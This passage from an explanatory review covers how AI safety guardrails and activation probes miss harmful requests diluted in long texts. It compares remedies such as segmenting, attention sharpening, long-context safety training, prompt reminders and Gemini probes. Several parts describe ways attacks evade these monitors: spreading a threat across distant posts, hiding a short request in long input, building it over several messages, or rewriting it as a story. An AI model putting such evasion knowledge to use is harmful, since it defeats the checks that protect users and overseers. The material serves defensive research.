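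Splitting changed two guardrails' average scores very little over five test sets, two of them adversarial: Qwen3Guard gained 1.8 points and PolyGuard lost 0.1. Both already scored about 80% on SafetyNIAH without splitting. PolyGuard also flags many short safe inputs, so checking more segments gives it more false alarms. Qwen3Guard's scores on two sets of long model responses did not change, which suggests that its lookup table specified no splitting for them.

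### Harm that spans several segments

Chen and colleagues used non-overlapping segments, so a cut can fall in the middle of a threat. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks the text in overlapping windows. A passage cut off at the end of one window appears whole in the next if it is shorter than the overlap.

Overlapping windows do not help when the parts of a threat are far apart. One post might name a member's street, another might mention when she leaves for work, and a third might say that someone should be waiting for her. A guardrail that reads them in separate windows may find nothing wrong with any of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes attacks that spread a harmful request in this way and says its method catches them, but the method can do so only if at least one window contains enough of the request to look harmful.

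The same problem can occur in a medicine leaflet, where a dose of four tablets may be safe at the strength given on the first page but dangerous at the strength given on the last. SafetyNIAH can't measure this weakness because each of its texts has a single needle that is harmful or harmless by itself.

Ronchetti's work on kNNGuard gives some indirect evidence about restoring detection. Longer stored examples raised its AUROC on long harmful prompts to 0.722. When Ronchetti also sampled the model's internal state at intervals through the text, instead of only at the last token, the score rose to 0.828. A second task, checking whether an answer agreed with a retrieved passage, required comparing two parts of the input. On this task, longer stored examples raised the score on long inputs only from 0.556 to 0.607, although they gave 0.853 on medium-length inputs. Local signs of harm therefore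 seem easier to recover than a relation between distant parts of a text.

### Sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues also tried to counter dilution without cutting up the text. In the most selective attention heads, they divided each raw score by a number below 1, called the temperature, before softmax converted the scores into weights. This widens the gaps between scores, so tokens that already had high scores receive more of the attention. The method can be applied without first locating the needle.

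In the earlier worked example, each token of a 50-token needle scored 3 higher than each of 32,000 haystack tokens, and the needle received 3% of the head's attention. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 6, and the needle's share becomes

50 × *e*^6 ÷ (50 × *e*^6 + 32,000) ≈ 39%

In a real text, sharpening also increases attention to any harmless token with a high score. This may be why the lowest temperatures did not work best. When the researchers sharpened 10% of the heads, a temperature of 0.5 gave an average F1 of 56% on the longest texts, compared with 49% at 0.1. The lower setting also reduced F1 on the shortest texts, from 83% to 79%.

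The table compares the two remedies on SafetyNIAH, with the lookup table choosing the settings for each.

| Guardrail | F1 on whole text | With splitting | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 50% | 77% | 64% |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 48% | 80% | 75% |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 54% | 83% | 76% |
| PolyGuard | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 80% | 85% | 83% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 76% | 84% | 79% |
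| Average | 65% | 82% | 76% |

Sharpening improved detection about two thirds as much as splitting and raised the false alarm rate less, from 17% to 22%. It used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single reading. It requires access to a guardrail's internals, while splitting also works with a commercial service.

These gains are good evidence that diluted attention in the selected heads causes some of the misses. But those heads seem to account for only part of the loss, as in the earlier amplification test. On the longest texts, the best fixed sharpening setting raised F1 from 40% to 56%, while the best fixed segment size raised it to 78%.

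Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to dilution. On the two sets of long model responses, sharpening lowered the false alarm rate from 26% to 20% and from 25% to 16%. The procedure never overturns a first verdict of "unsafe", so these reductions probably come from texts that first received an unreadable answer, which counted as an error. NemotronGuardV3, which often gave such answers to long texts, was among the guardrails that improved most.

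Both remedies also raised F1 when the filler was conversations, code or Chinese text. With conversations, splitting raised the average F1 from 47% to 71%, and sharpening raised it to 59%. Half of these texts were unsafe, so flagging every one would have given an F1 of 67%.

### Training on long harmful texts

Developers can also train chat models to respond safely to harm in long texts. Huang and colleagues built a training set called LongSafety, which is unrelated to Lu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. It has 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens, each pairing a long text and a question with a safe answer. In some examples only the question is harmful, in others part of the text is, and in the rest the whole text is.

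The researchers trained six open models on this set and tested them on LongSafetyBench. All six chose the safe response more often, with an average gain of about 8 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, from 51% to 67%, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43% to 51%. Half of the benchmark's tasks also appear in the training set, but all six models improved more on the other half, so the gains don't come simply from practising the benchmark's tasks.

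Harm awareness rose by only about 4 points on average. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 71% to 76%, much less than the safe response score did. The training seems to have changed how the models responded to harm they noticed more than whether they noticed it. This fits the explanation that an assigned task competes with safety, although multiple-choice answers are limited evidence for it.

To test whether the long texts mattered, Huang and colleagues made a control set with the same questions and answers but no long texts. They mixed each version with equal amounts of ordinary long-text training data, so both groups of models practised reading long inputs.

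| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B, safe responses | Llama-3.1-8B, safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 51% | 43% |
| Short safety examples and ordinary long texts | 59% | 50% |
| Long safety examples and ordinary long texts | 64% | 55% |

In tests by Huang and colleagues, short safety training combined with general long-text training produced more than 60% of the gain from safety training on long texts. The long version did better for both models by 4 to 5 points, or fewer than 50 questions in a test of about 1,000, and they conclude that the short version can't replace it. Two widely used sets of short safety examples helped much less, raising Llama's score by 2 to 3 points and leaving Qwen's almost unchanged. The choice of questions and answers therefore mattered at least as much as the length of the text.

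Training helped least when only part of a text was harmful, which is the situation a moderator faces. The safe response score rose by an average of about 2 points on these tasks, compared with about 11 points when the harm was in the question and 12 when the whole text was harmful. In Huang and colleagues' results, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 52% to 43% on partly harmful texts, although they write that every model improved on all three types. A shortage of examples does not obviously explain the smaller gain, since the researchers say they had particular trouble collecting texts that were harmful throughout, where scores rose most.

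### Safety reminders in the prompt

A developer can also add a reminder to the prompt, which requires no training. Lu and colleagues tested two published reminders on four models. Self-Reminder tells the model to answer responsibly, and Goal Prioritization tells it to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The first three columns of figures show how often the models answered safely when the request came with a document.

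| Model | No reminder | Self-Reminder | Goal Prioritization | Expected with Goal Prioritization from the scoring rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 87% | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 76% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 46% | 76% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 60% | 84% | 93% |

Lu and colleagues point out that a gap between long and short inputs remains even with the stronger reminder, though part of it may again come from the two-answer scoring rule. The last column allows for this rule by squaring each model's score on requests without a document. The rule could account for all of GPT-4o's remaining gap, but it leaves about 8 points unexplained for Llama and 12 for Qwen.

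A reminder of one or two sentences thus restored most of the lost safety without shortening the document or changing its subject, so the models must have been able to find the harmful request in most cases. They may have detected it without the reminder but given it too little weight, or they may have detected it only because of the reminder. Leaving out the reminder and asking a model whether the request was harmful would not fully show which explanation is right, because the question would itself act as a reminder.

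The test used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Before adopting such a reminder, a developer would need to check how often it makes the model refuse harmless requests about long documents. The documents were also much shorter than the moderator's thread. Reminders are less useful for guardrails and for models that pick harmful sentences from a list, because their prompts already include an instruction to look for harm.

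### Reading a model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on another model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. Since the model produces these anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

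Most of the probes' training data was short, but they were also tested on harmful requests placed among collections of computer code. Similarly built harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A 50-token request would be less than a ten-thousandth of a prompt that long.

All the probes begin by reading the activation for each token at a layer in the middle of the model. They differ mainly in how they combine this information into a single score:

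- A linear probe with averaging multiplies each activation by learned weights to get a score for each token, then takes the mean.
- An attention probe first passes the activations through a small neural network, then uses softmax to give some tokens more weight than others.
- A MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which takes the highest score that any token receives. The probe adds these maximums together.
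- A rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

Averaging token scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long text because the harmless tokens dilute its score. If 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and harmless tokens score −1, the mean with 200 harmless tokens is 1.2, which counts as harmful because it is above zero. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the mean is almost exactly −1. An attention probe can reduce this effect, but harmless tokens still receive some of its weight and can together outweigh the harmful ones. Using the maximum score avoids this dilution because adding harmless text does not lower the maximum.

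The table shows each detector's error rates. The last column covers conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious only over several messages.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks over several messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with averaging | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% |
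| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 1.2% | 29% |
| MultiMax probe | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 31% |
| Rolling-window probe | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% |

The short and long attacks came from different requests, so a lower miss rate on the long ones does not mean that length made detection easier. Comparing probes on the same long attacks is more informative. The rolling-window probe caught 97% of them without training on long inputs, so Gemini's activations must have contained usable signs of the harmful request even in very long prompts. The older probes lost those signs when they combined the tokens. This does not show that Gemini uses the same information when it answers.

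Comparing the two attention probes also shows whether short training data causes misses, a direct test that is missing for guardrails. Training on long inputs cut the miss rate from 88% to 1%, so the lack of long examples was a cause of that design's failures. But it made training 22 times as expensive, largely because the activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues recommend changing the probe's design instead.

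Taking a maximum has the same drawback as splitting a text, because each added token is another chance for a false alarm. When the researchers replaced the weighted average with maximums in an attention probe trained in the usual way, the probe caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over 10 tokens avoids much of this problem because one unusual token is no longer enough to raise the score.

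Attacks that develop over several messages remain harder to detect. A token's activation can reflect earlier parts of the conversation, so the activations in a 10-token window can hold more information than the 10 tokens of text alone. Even so, the rolling-window probe missed 26% of these attacks, nearly twice as many as the prompted Gemini model.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe scores every prompt and classifies the clear cases, while Gemini examines the prompts whose scores fall between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower overall error rate than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. In one comparison, the combination did better than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

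These findings informed Google's use of probes in public versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from prepared tests of one kind of misuse, and a probe for threats or abuse would need its own training data and tests. Deliberate evasion is still a problem, as the rolling-window probe missed 42% of the short attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.
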